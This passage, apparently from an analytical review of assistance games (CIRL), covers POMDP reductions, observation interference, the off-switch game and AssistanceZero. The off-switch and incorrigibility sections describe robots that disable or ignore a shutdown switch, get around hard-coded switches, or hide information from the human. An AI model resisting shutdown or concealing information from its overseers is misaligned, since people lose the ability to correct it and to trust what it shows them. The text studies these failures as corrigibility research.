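| 5 | 135 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4 |
| 10 | 270 | 1,048,576 | 4,194,304 | 4 |

The number of hidden states grows in proportion to the number of recipes, but each additional recipe quadruples the number of actions the coordinator can choose from. Hadfield-Menell timed exact value iteration, the standard method of working backwards from the last step, on a kitchen with only two ingredients. It took about 4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three, and with four it ran out of memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes. With three ingredients, it had found no solution after two hours.

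The reduction still helps in theory. A decision rule is a list of $|\Theta|$ actions, so a planner can write out one rule at a time, evaluate it and reuse the memory for the next. For horizons no longer than the problem's description, finding the optimal value of a CIRL game therefore stays within PSPACE, the same class as ordinary POMDP planning and probably easier than NEXP. But the planner still has to consider an exponential number of rules, so it runs out of time on a small kitchen problem. Malik and colleagues later removed the decision rules from the search, which reduced the number of actions to R's own four.

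The reduction is more useful for proving results than for controlling a robot. Corollary 1 justifies any approximate method that tracks R's belief and discards the rest of the history, even if no one ever solves the coordinator's problem exactly.

### Is the game nothing more than a POMDP?

The formal claim needs more than equal optimal values, because by that standard most cooperative problems would just be POMDPs. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013), a tutorial, presents the common-information approach for controllers that share part of their history, and notes that it also covers a wider class of models.

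Nayyar and colleagues write that one can define common information for any sequential decision problem. Even if the controllers share no information, a coordinator can write out all their instructions in advance. A power grid with a controller in every town therefore has such a reduction, but the controllers still have a coordination problem.

In the kitchen, R can't give H a decision rule, and H can't choose how R interprets the rule she uses. The coordinator POMDP builds H's obedience into the transition probabilities, so she has no incentives for anyone to study and can't misunderstand R. If the two cooks only ever make sandwiches, neither can do better in the game by changing alone, but the coordinator POMDP treats their behaviour as a single poor policy, which the coordinator improves by changing both cooks' parts at once.

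Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that computing an optimal policy pair is not the same as "solving" a CIRL game, because a real robot must cope with a human whose strategy it doesn't know. The reduction assumes that someone can program both players, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality", though they suggest it might help in training people to be better teachers. If H and R were two programs by the same developer, the assumption would hold and the formal claim would be close to true. With a person in H's place, R can compute the coordinator's solution and play its own half, but it then relies on her to play hers. This can fail in the kitchen example, which has eight good opening moves, because H and R may each pick a different one. The reduction doesn't address how two players settle on a convention, since the coordinator chooses both policies.

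The two reductions together therefore don't establish the formal claim. The hidden-reward POMDP describes R's actual position but takes H's policy as given. Solving the coordinator POMDP produces H's policy, but neither player occupies the coordinator's position. The reductions support only a claim about computation, that solving a POMDP can give the highest value H and R could reach together and a policy pair that reaches it.

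### When both players have private observations

Even the computational claim weakens if H and R can each see things the other can't. Suppose that at every step H tastes the dish and R reads a thermometer, and each gets a private yes-or-no answer. After five steps H has 32 possible tasting histories, which with two possible recipes makes 64 private situations. There are $4^{64}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, rules that assign one of four actions to each situation. The coordinator also needs a rule for R, which now has private information too. The coordinator's hidden state has to include both histories and keeps growing, so the argument behind Theorem 1 no longer gives a state space of size $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$.

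Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues study such games in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They add to CIRL a set of possible observations for each player and a distribution over those observations that depends on the new state and both players' actions. These games are computationally equivalent to two-player Dec-POMDPs, so finding an optimal policy pair is NEXP-hard in general. If the players share all their private information, the problem becomes a POMDP again.

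Emmons and colleagues mainly ask whether a robot that shares H's goals would ever hide information from her. They say that an action of R interferes with H's observations if another action available to R would tell her more and have the same effect on the state and the reward. If R knows nothing that H doesn't, some optimal policy pair involves no such action. In one example, R tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on its chips, on a remote machine. The installation works half the time, and H then decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if CUDA is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, she does best not to run it and gets 0. With a log, she can see whether the installation worked, so she runs the experiment only if it did and averages 1/2. The optimal robot therefore turns logging on.

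When R has private information, it may need to interfere with what H observes. Suppose H sees a list of available CUDA versions, but only R knows which ones are compatible with her other software, and R can't send her a message. R's best policy is to hide the incompatible versions. Emmons and colleagues use this example to prove that in some games every optimal policy pair requires R to interfere. Hiding an entry, taken alone, leaves H with less information, but if she knows R's policy, she can infer from the shortened list which versions will work. When they redefine interference to take R's whole policy into account, every game has an optimal policy pair without it. R also doesn't need to hide entries if it can send H unlimited messages.

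Given enough time, a coordinator could find all of these optimal pairs. Other reasons to interfere arise when H doesn't behave as a coordinator would tell her to. Suppose H is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and slightly about the brand of processor. R knows neither preference but will later have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her.

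If both machines on offer are CPU machines, H's choice reveals only which brand she prefers. R can make one of them look like a GPU machine to learn whether she prefers GPUs or CPUs. A coordinator could avoid this by telling H to pick the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. Emmons and colleagues consider that implausible, since H would have to ignore her preference between the two machines. If she just picks the one she likes better, R's best response is to interfere with what she sees. R doesn't need to interfere if R and H can send each other messages.

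H may also make mistakes. In another example, she chooses between two command-line flags. One is worth 0, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. R can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which flag is better. Suppose she picks each flag with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected value. After reading the summary, she compares 4 with 0 and earns 3.93 on average. After reading the manual, she compares 1 with 0 half the time and 7 with 0 the other half. She often errs in the first case, so her average falls to 3.86. R should therefore show her the summary, even though neither of them has private information. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every degree of this kind of irrationality, there is a game in which R has to interfere.

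They also simulated a shopper choosing among five products, each worth the sum of two random attributes. H could see one attribute of every product, R could see the other attribute of some of them, and R could hide products by making them look worthless to her. When R had no private observations, every product it hid lowered the average reward. Hiding became more useful as R saw more, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also removed H's information about it. If H chose almost at random, R did best to hide as many products as it could and in effect make the choice for her. H's choices came from a formula, so the simulations show what an optimal robot would do with such a shopper, but not whether real shoppers behave that way.

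## What the robot gets from planning against a fixed human model

The coordinator plans for both players, but a designer who fixes H's policy in advance only has to plan for R. This reduces the assistance game to a hidden-reward POMDP, a reduction that Laidlaw and colleagues credit to Shah and colleagues' *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020).

### R's problem once H's policy is fixed

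The hidden-reward POMDP needs a reward that depends on R's action alone, so the designer averages over what H might do:

$$r(s, \theta, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

Let $h_t$ be everything R has seen before it chooses its action at time $t$. If R follows the policy $\pi^R$, a particular $\theta$ and sequence of states and actions has the probability

$$P_0(s_0, \theta) \prod_t \pi^H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; \pi^R(a^R_t \mid h_t)\; T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t).$$

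This probability is the same in the game and in the POMDP, because H follows the same policy in both. Each policy of R therefore earns the same expected reward in both, so an optimal policy for the POMDP is R's best response in the game.

So far H looks only at the counter and her recipe. If she also reacts to what happened earlier, the designer has to add her memory $m$ to the state:

$$P(s', m', \theta', a^H \mid s, m, \theta, a^R) = \pi^H(a^H \mid s, m, \theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \mathbb{1}[m' = f(m, s, a^H, a^R)]\; \mathbb{1}[\theta' = \theta],$$

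where $f$ describes how her memory changes. A cook who won't touch the tomatoes once R has reached for the bread adds a single yes-or-no entry to the state. A cook whose choices depend on the entire history adds far more. With four actions each, the players have 16 joint actions per step, so there are over a million possible histories after five steps.

If H's memory $m$ depends only on what both players saw, R can compute it, and $\theta$ is still the only unknown. If H remembers things R never saw, R also needs a belief about those. H's memory can even include R's belief, so a human who teaches also fits into a single-agent problem once someone has specified her policy.

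A designer can easily overlook that H's behavior depends on what she has learned so far. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), R helps a person choose among options whose payoffs she must learn by trial. The experiments trained a separate policy for R against each of several human learning rules and measured the average shortfall over 100,000 runs. With the right model of how H learned, R helped under all four of the suboptimal rules. When R assumed that H already knew the best option and only occasionally slipped, it mistook her early experiments for settled preferences, and its help could leave her worse off than no help.

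### Some fixed model is always good enough

The best argument that planning against a fixed human model is sufficient is that R's policy in an optimal pair is always a best response to H's, and so solves the hidden-reward POMDP in which H follows her policy. Any other optimal solution of that POMDP earns the same reward, so it also forms an optimal pair with her policy. A designer who had H's policy could therefore use any exact POMDP algorithm to find an optimal policy for R. Planning against a fixed human can thus produce any optimal robot behaviour, including correctly interpreting a human who teaches.

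The designer still has to find H's half, though. The value of an optimal pair is

$$\max_{\pi^H} \max_{\pi^R} J(\pi^H, \pi^R),$$

and the hidden-reward POMDP covers only the inner maximisation. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues take the two in the opposite order. They score each assistant policy by the reward it earns with the human policy that responds to it best, which leaves them a search over assistant policies alone. H's policy then comes out of the calculation, but only on the assumption that she responds optimally.

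Designers who fix H's policy usually get it from a formula for approximately rational choice or from recordings of people. They can also leave parts of it to be inferred. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, by De Peuter and Kaski, considers an assistant that only gives advice to a person who may have biases, and that infers those biases during the interaction. This adds the unknown bias to the hidden state next to $\theta$. All these methods describe how H does behave. They don't address whether she could get more out of R by behaving differently, but a designer can ignore that question if the fixed model already produces a good enough robot.

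### Asking, waiting and hedging

Many of the behaviours that make assistance games attractive require only a fixed human model, as long as the human's actions reveal something about the reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recalls the standard result that an agent that can't learn anything more about its reward function may as well replace its uncertainty with the average reward. If H's actions gave R no information about $\theta$, R would plan for the reward averaged over the meals H might want.

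Suppose R has to commit to a sandwich or soup and gets a reward of 1 for choosing the one H wants. If both are equally likely, committing immediately earns 1/2 on average. R could instead first watch H take one ingredient, which H picks at random among the units her recipe needs. If R then guesses soup after tomatoes and a sandwich after anything else, it is right 3/4 of the time. Waiting delays the reward by one step, so with a discount factor of $\gamma$ it earns $3\gamma/4$ on average, and R waits whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 2/3.

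Questions work the same way. If H answers truthfully and each answer reduces the reward by $c$, then asking yields $1 - c$, and R should ask at the start if $c$ is below 1/2. After seeing her take bread, R assigns the sandwich probability 8/11, so it should ask only if $c$ is below 3/11. R asks less as it becomes more certain, without an explicit rule for when to ask.

R can also hedge by starting with the meat, which both recipes need. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a purer case, in which R learns nothing about the reward until time $t$ and then learns all of it from H. Until then R can only weigh the average reward of its actions against how well it will be able to serve each possible $\theta$ afterwards:

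$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k<t} \gamma^k \bar{R}(s_k, a_k) + \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[V^*_\theta(s_t)\big]\right],$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the reward averaged over $\theta$ and $V^*_\theta$ is the best value R can achieve once it knows $\theta$. Suppose throwing out the last tomatoes gives H a tidier counter worth 0.1 but makes soup impossible. At even odds, it also costs R half of the later reward of 1. R keeps the tomatoes unless $\gamma^t$ is below 0.2, that is, unless the order lies so far off that it hardly counts. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* concedes that its human policy, which announces the whole reward function at once, is simplistic.

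H doesn't think about R's beliefs in any of these cases. She takes what she needs and answers when R asks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, summarises Shah and colleagues' argument for assistance over reward learning, which is that a single policy both learns the reward and acts on it, and active learning emerges from that. This advantage comes from R's side of the problem, so a hidden-reward POMDP has it too.

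### The off switch

Deference is the behaviour that drew the most attention from AI safety researchers, who worry that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. In the off-switch game, R is considering an action but does not know its value $U$ to H. R can take the action at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for H to either let it proceed or switch it off.

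Let $U$ be +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and suppose H knows which it is. If R acts at once, the expected value is $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$. If R waits and H makes no mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$. R therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when H is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever R thinks the action could be either good or bad.

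Now suppose H makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$ in either case. Waiting then yields

$$0.6(1 - \varepsilon) \times 10 - 0.4\,\varepsilon \times 10 = 6 - 10\varepsilon,$$

so R waits if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.4 and otherwise acts without asking. If $p$ is R's probability that the action is good, acting yields $20p - 10$ and waiting yields $10p - 10\varepsilon$. For any $p$ of at least 1/2, R therefore defers only if $\varepsilon < 1 - p$, meaning that H is less likely to choose wrongly than the action is to be bad.

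| R's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, H never errs | Waiting, H errs 10% of the time | R's choice if H errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | wait |
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | wait |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.5 | act |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | act |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the lower rows with a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is confident about what it should do and the toddler is not a good judge, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. They also show that a designer who gets R to defer by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants reduces the value R generates. In their simulations, that value peaked when R's uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian belief, and a given incentive to defer reduced it more when R had more actions to choose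 from.

This result doesn't depend on modeling H as a player in a game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their human "game-theoretically" and name this as the main difference from the hidden-goal MDP. They add that if R treated H as an ordinary part of the environment, it would never strictly prefer to wait. But they have in mind an environment that presses the switch at random, regardless of $U$. If H allowed the action with a fixed probability $q$, waiting would yield $2q$, which can't exceed 2. A hidden-reward POMDP also puts H in the environment, but her policy there depends on $\theta$, and the argument needs only that dependence. Their theorem itself takes as given a policy for H, who looks at $U$ and picks the better option. Because she moves last, she has nothing to gain by teaching R, and her choice doesn't depend on her beliefs about R.

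The one-shot set-up makes the result look stronger than it would in a longer game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that H's decision is R's only source of information, and that if R had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the 2020 assistance paper, notes in his *Alignment Newsletter* that the game ends after H's choice. In a longer game, he argues, R could disable the switch, do something it knows to be harmless and keep watching H until it understood her objection. He does not think this would be catastrophic.

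### When R's reward model is wrong

All of this assumes that R starts with a sound set of hypotheses about the reward. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops that assumption. In its example, $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and R can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, which either earns 2 or loses 50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and R believes the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$. R then expects to earn either 2 or 54 from it. Both exceed the safe action's 1, so R takes the risky action whatever H recommends.

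One time in twenty, R is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the average. H can't make up for that with any strategy, because the most she can get in the other cases is 2. An off switch that R is free to ignore doesn't help, because a faulty R interprets every instruction using the wrong reward function and still expects at least 2 from continuing. If the programmers hard-code R to obey the switch, H can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if R takes the risky one anyway. She then gets 1 when R works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average.

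The hard-coded switch also fails if R can find a way around it. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a working robot then shuts itself down too. Carey also tries to make R indifferent to shutdown by giving it a reward for shutting down equal to what it expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch lowers R's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain. He concludes that designers should want a small, verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the program contains serious errors. His examples are consistent with the earlier theorems, which require R's belief about $\theta$ to be correct, because no amount of evidence corrects the faulty robot's belief.

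Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raises a related objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. R becomes less uncertain as it learns, and once it has nothing left to learn, it maximises a known objective and has no reason to defer. The lower rows of the table show the start of this. Rohin Shah replies that both objections are a problem only if R's belief is wrong. A robot with a reasonable prior that has learned everything it can will already know that people do not like to be killed, and can safely act on what it knows. He accepts that a robot with wrong beliefs would quite likely disobey a shutdown command. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants Carey's point but notes that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others.

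In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell answers that R should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero. Carey's numbers show how much this can achieve. Suppose the faulty robot gives the true sign a probability of 1% and assumes that H orders a needless shutdown 0.5% of the time. When she orders one, R's belief in the true sign rises to about 50%, because she would be very unlikely to give that order if the wrong sign were correct. R now expects to lose about 11 by continuing, so it shuts down. If R had started at 0.01%, one order would not be enough to make it shut down, and if it had started at zero, no number of orders would be enough.

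So the answer protects only against errors that somebody gave appreciable weight beforehand. It doesn't help another of Carey's robots, which can't tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one when H asks for the better one. Shah also doubts that a computer could handle a prior broad enough for Russell's purpose.

Carey's objection is a reason not to rely on reward uncertainty for safety, but it doesn't help settle whether assistance games add anything to single-agent planning, because a robot that computes its half of an optimal policy pair from the wrong reward function makes the same mistakes as one that uses that reward function to plan against a fixed human model.

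### When R knows something H does not

In the original off-switch game, H knows everything relevant, so R loses nothing by leaving the decision to a rational human. Garber and colleagues give R private information too. In their main example, H wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. R has written code that suits one version or the other, and only R knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

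| Value of running the code | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| H has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| H has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If R always waits for permission, H does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and to agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. This earns them 1 on average. They do better if R runs the old code without asking, which earns 1 on average, and waits only with the new code, which H then allows only on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. This raises their overall average to 7/4, so a perfectly rational H is better off when R sometimes acts without asking her. Garber and colleagues show that no pair of policies does better.

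In both cases, H's policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. A designer who had fixed that policy from the start would have found the better robot by solving an ordinary POMDP, so this exception to deference doesn't depend on a strategic human either. The game matters more for the comparisons Garber and colleagues make next. They prove that giving H more information, or letting the players exchange a limited number of messages, can make R defer less in optimal play. H may act differently once she has new information, and a designer couldn't tell how from a human policy estimated before the change.

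Some designers prefer the deference to the extra reward. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives R five separate utility functions, ranked from deference first to the task reward last, and weights them so that a lower one can't outweigh a higher one. He claims to prove that R is then corrigible, meaning open to correction and shutdown, in one round of the partially observable game. In the file example, requiring R to always wait lowers the average reward by 3/4 of a unit.

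### Building houses with a fixed human model

Until recently, nearly all the evidence on assistance games came from toy problems with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues trained R to help a Minecraft player build a house without having seen the plan. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions, though most actions are invalid at any given moment. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

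Laidlaw and colleagues first needed a human model, and they compared eight. Two were trained with reinforcement learning to finish the house efficiently. These predicted real players badly and built far too fast, with about 80% of the house complete after three minutes, against 25% for people. Three were trained to imitate recordings of five people over 18 sessions. These predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The last three combined imitation with planning, and they predicted people well and built at roughly the human pace. Laidlaw and colleagues used one of these for their final assistant. They also found that imitation models with a memory predicted people better than those without one.

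Even with H's policy fixed, R's planning problem was very hard. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that improves a policy by trial and error without predicting what will happen next. When trained with the standard version, R built none of the house. They attribute this to noise in the reward, which depends on H's actions as well as R's and can be negative even after a sensible guess. Early in training most of R's changes are wrong, so the easiest thing for R to learn is to build nothing.

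Rewarding R only for the blocks it placed helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since R might gain by stopping H from placing blocks that R could place instead.

Laidlaw and colleagues' solution, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by simulating possible continuations and using a neural network to evaluate them. This kind of search requires the next state and the reward, which here both depend on the hidden plan. The researchers therefore added two outputs to the network. One predicts which block belongs in each cell, and the other predicts H's next action. R uses these predictions to simulate the future, and training moves the network's choices towards those the search produces. Switching off the search after training made no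 difference to the results, so the gain came from better training rather than extra computation during play.

| Assistant, tested with an imitation model of H | House completed | H's building actions | Share of house built by R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | n/a |
| PPO, standard version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

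Laidlaw and colleagues then trained AssistanceZero against their preferred human model and compared it with an assistant that imitated an expert human helper. The simulated human needed 245 actions when working alone, 241 with the imitating assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero.

In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, and then, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant and with an expert human helper. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Several liked that it learned from corrections, removing the other misplaced blocks after they broke one or two.

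This result supports the sufficiency claim at least as well as it supports assistance games, though Laidlaw and colleagues present it as a success for the latter. R planned against one fixed model, estimated from at most a few hours of play, and it helped people who were not in the data and interpreted their corrections properly. PPO failed on the same problem, which suggests that better planning mattered more here than a more strategic human would have.

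The result doesn't show that planning against a fixed human model produces all the robot behaviour worth having. Half of the recorded sessions included a human helper, so the fixed model already reflected some of the ways people act when they are being helped. The task also favours this approach, because a person who lays out a foundation shows where the walls will go whether or not she means to. Laidlaw and colleagues had no robot from a jointly optimal pair to compare with theirs. The gap between 3.1 and 4.0 could come from worse predictions of the house, or from signals that people would give a partner they expected to understand them.

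## What changes when the human teaches

A person who knows a robot is learning from her may have reason to act differently than she would alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this in a version of the assistance game modelled on apprenticeship. H and R take turns during a learning phase, and R then works alone in a deployment phase.

Their Theorem 3 concerns the isolated expert, who takes whatever action earns the most on her own turn. Write $\pi^E$ for her policy and $\text{br}(\pi)$ for the best response to a policy $\pi$. The robot $\text{br}(\pi^E)$ is a literal robot, since it reads H as an isolated expert. The theorem says that in some games

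$$\text{br}(\text{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E,$$

so H's best response to a literal robot isn't the behaviour that the robot expects from her. She can earn more by giving up a little reward on her own turn to improve what R does later.

### Paperclips and staples

In the example behind the theorem, H and R each act once to make office supplies, and H goes first. H can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. R can make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to H and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$, so $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples are worth $\theta p + (1-\theta) q$. R starts with the belief that $\theta$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

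The isolated expert makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. One of each always earns her exactly 1, and the better of her other options earns more than that unless $\theta$ is exactly 1/2, where all three tie. R sees what she makes, works out the average $\theta$ that fits, and chooses the batch with the highest expected value:

| H makes | R's average $\theta$ | Value of 90 staples | Value of 50 of each | Value of 90 paperclips |
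|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1/4 | 67.5 | 50 | 22.5 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Two paperclips | 3/4 | 22.5 | 50 | 67.5 |

R therefore copies H's choice on a larger scale. Now suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so H slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, she earns 1.02, and R then makes 90 staples worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she earns 1, and R then makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on R's.

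For any $\theta$ below 1/2, two staples lead to a total of $2(1-\theta) + 90(1-\theta) = 92(1-\theta)$, while one of each leads to 51. H is indifferent when

$$92(1-\theta) = 51, \quad \text{so} \quad \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446.$$

By symmetry, she is also indifferent between making one of each and making two paperclips at $\theta = 51/92$ (about 0.554). Her best response is therefore to make one of each when $\theta$ is in $[41/92, 51/92]$, the same interval Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report for the optimal policy pair.

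An anonymous NIPS referee of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues complained that the supplement's proof of Theorem 3 "does not sound mathematically". The comparison above is enough to prove the theorem, with the caveat that Bayes' rule alone doesn't determine what R should conclude if an isolated expert makes one of each. That has probability zero, because $\theta$ is almost never exactly 1/2. The reading in the table is still the natural one, because if the expert sometimes slips, and does so equally often at $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, the average $\theta$ after one of each is 1/2.

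R doesn't have to change its policy when H starts to teach. Its average $\theta$ after two staples falls from 1/4 to about 0.22, and after one of each it stays at 1/2, so the same batches remain best. A designer who wrongly modelled H as an isolated expert would still have built the robot that belongs to the optimal pair. Theorem 3 therefore counts against the isolated expert as a prediction of what people will do, but in this game it doesn't count against the sufficiency claim.

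### How much teaching is worth

The paper's main text doesn't give average totals for the game, but they are easy to calculate. With an isolated expert, the total is 92 times the larger of $\theta$ and $1-\theta$. That larger value averages 3/4, so the players earn 69 on average. Teaching changes the total only inside the interval. The gain rises from 0 at either end to 5 in the middle, where the total is 51 instead of 46. Averaged over all $\theta$, the gain is the area of a triangle with base 10/92 and height 5, or about 0.27.

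If R knew $\theta$ from the start, H could always make two of whichever item she liked better, and R would make 50 of each whenever $\theta$ was between 4/9 and 5/9. This adds 5/18, or about 0.28, to the isolated expert's total.

| | Average total |
|---|---|
| H is an isolated expert | 69.00 |
| H teaches | 69.27 |
| R knows $\theta$ | 69.28 |

Teaching recovers about 98% of what the players lose because R doesn't know the reward, but that loss was only 0.4% of the total. The isolated expert's choice already shows R which item she prefers, and R needs to know more only when she is close to indifferent.

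H can also teach too much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate R's inference with a human who makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 1/3 and 2/3. Her three actions are equally likely, so on average they narrow down $\theta$ as much as three actions can. But R responds with 50 of each a third of the time, often when 90 of one item would be worth more, and the average total drops to about 68.1, which is worse than if she had never thought about R. In an assistance game H cares about R's knowledge only as far as it raises the shared reward, whereas in research on optimal teaching, efficient learning is the teacher's objective.

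The gain can be far larger in other games. Suppose H wants the contents of one of $N$ closed boxes, and each box is equally likely to be the one she wants. She touches a box, which doesn't affect the reward, and then R opens one, earning 1 if it is the right box and 0 otherwise. An isolated expert has no reason to prefer touching one box over another, so suppose she picks one at random. R then learns nothing and opens the right box with probability $1/N$. If H instead touches the box she wants and R opens the box she touched, R always opens the right one. With ten boxes, teaching raises the average reward from 0.1 to 1.

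H can't reach that outcome alone, however. Touching boxes at random and ignoring the touches are best responses to each other, because R learns nothing from random touches and H gains nothing by touching the right box if R ignores her. In the paperclip game, R already interpreted one of each in a useful way, so H could start teaching and R would follow. Here both players have to change, by adopting a convention that a touch means "open this one".

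The box game is therefore a better argument against the sufficiency claim than the paperclip game. If the robot's plan assumes that H acts like the isolated expert, the robot learns nothing when she points. The designer could model H as someone who points, but recordings made with a robot that didn't respond might never show her doing it. The sceptic can fairly reply that people point at things anyway, and that a model fitted to how they behave with each other would include pointing.

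In any such game, teaching can add at most the difference between the reward the players would get if R knew $\theta$ and the reward they get with an isolated expert. This difference is 5/18 with the paperclips and $1 - 1/N$ with the boxes. It is large when the isolated expert acts the same way for goals that require different actions from R, and small when her ordinary behaviour already reveals the goal, as it mostly did in Fern and colleagues' doorman game.

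H's available actions limit how much of the difference she can recover. If she can reach only $M$ of the $N$ boxes, she has $M$ signals and R succeeds at most $M/N$ of the time. If touching the nearest box carries no penalty and touching any other carries a penalty of $c$, then teaching by touch yields an average reward of $1 - c(N-1)/N$. With ten boxes and a penalty of 0.1, the average is still 0.91.

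### Does H need different abilities from R?

Another NIPS referee of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper noticed that H and R have different actions in the paperclip game and asked whether this was why the isolated expert falls short. It is the reason in that game. Suppose R had the same choices as H: two paperclips, two staples or one of each. One of each would earn 1 whatever $\theta$ was, and R would expect the better of the other two options to earn at least 1. R would never strictly prefer the mixed batch, so it would only need to know whether $\theta$ was above or below 1/2, which the isolated expert's choice shows. Teaching helps in the original game because R makes 100 items if it splits its production and only 90 if it doesn't.

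The theorem doesn't depend on such a difference in general. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that watches someone walk and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. It knows that walking on the pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed, an isolated expert is equally likely to take either route, and if it isn't, she keeps to the pavement. A pedagogic human walks on the grass whenever it is allowed, to show the robot that it is.

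This becomes a game if R walks next, with the same two routes. Suppose the grass is a shortcut for R, worth 1 if it is allowed and −1 if it isn't, the pavement is worth 0, and both cases are equally likely. R takes the shortcut if it sees an isolated expert on the grass. If it sees her on the pavement, its belief that the grass is allowed falls to 1/3, so it stays on the pavement. R therefore takes the shortcut a quarter of the time and earns 1/4 on average. If H instead always takes the grass when it is allowed, R earns 1/2 on average, as much as if it knew the rule. H loses nothing by doing this, R's policy stays the same, and H and R have identical abilities.

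### Simulated teachers on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a task in which H and R can make the same moves. In the learning phase, H steers a robot around a grid while R watches. R then starts from a random square and steers for itself. Each square's reward depends on either three or ten features, weighted by $\theta$, so some areas of the grid are worth more than others.

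R used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that assumes H is a noisy isolated expert and looks for weights that would produce the feature totals along her path. H's exact best response to this robot is itself the solution of a POMDP, whose state includes R's belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore approximated it by choosing the path $\tau$ that maximises

$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2.$$

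Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the total of each feature along the path, and $\phi_\theta$ is the total R would expect on average from someone with H's true $\theta$. The first term is H's own reward, and the second, weighted by $\eta$, penalizes paths that would mislead R.

In the paper's example, the grid has two areas of high reward. The isolated expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so R learns where the maximum is and little else. The teacher visits both, so R's estimate of the reward is much closer to the truth.

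Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled 500 values of $\theta$ for each number of features and ran both kinds of human on each. They mainly measured regret, the reward R loses by following its estimate of $\theta$ instead of the true value. R had significantly lower regret after watching the teacher, with both three and ten features. Its estimates were also significantly better on two other measures, where the advantage was larger with three features. The researchers take this to mean that three features are easier to teach.

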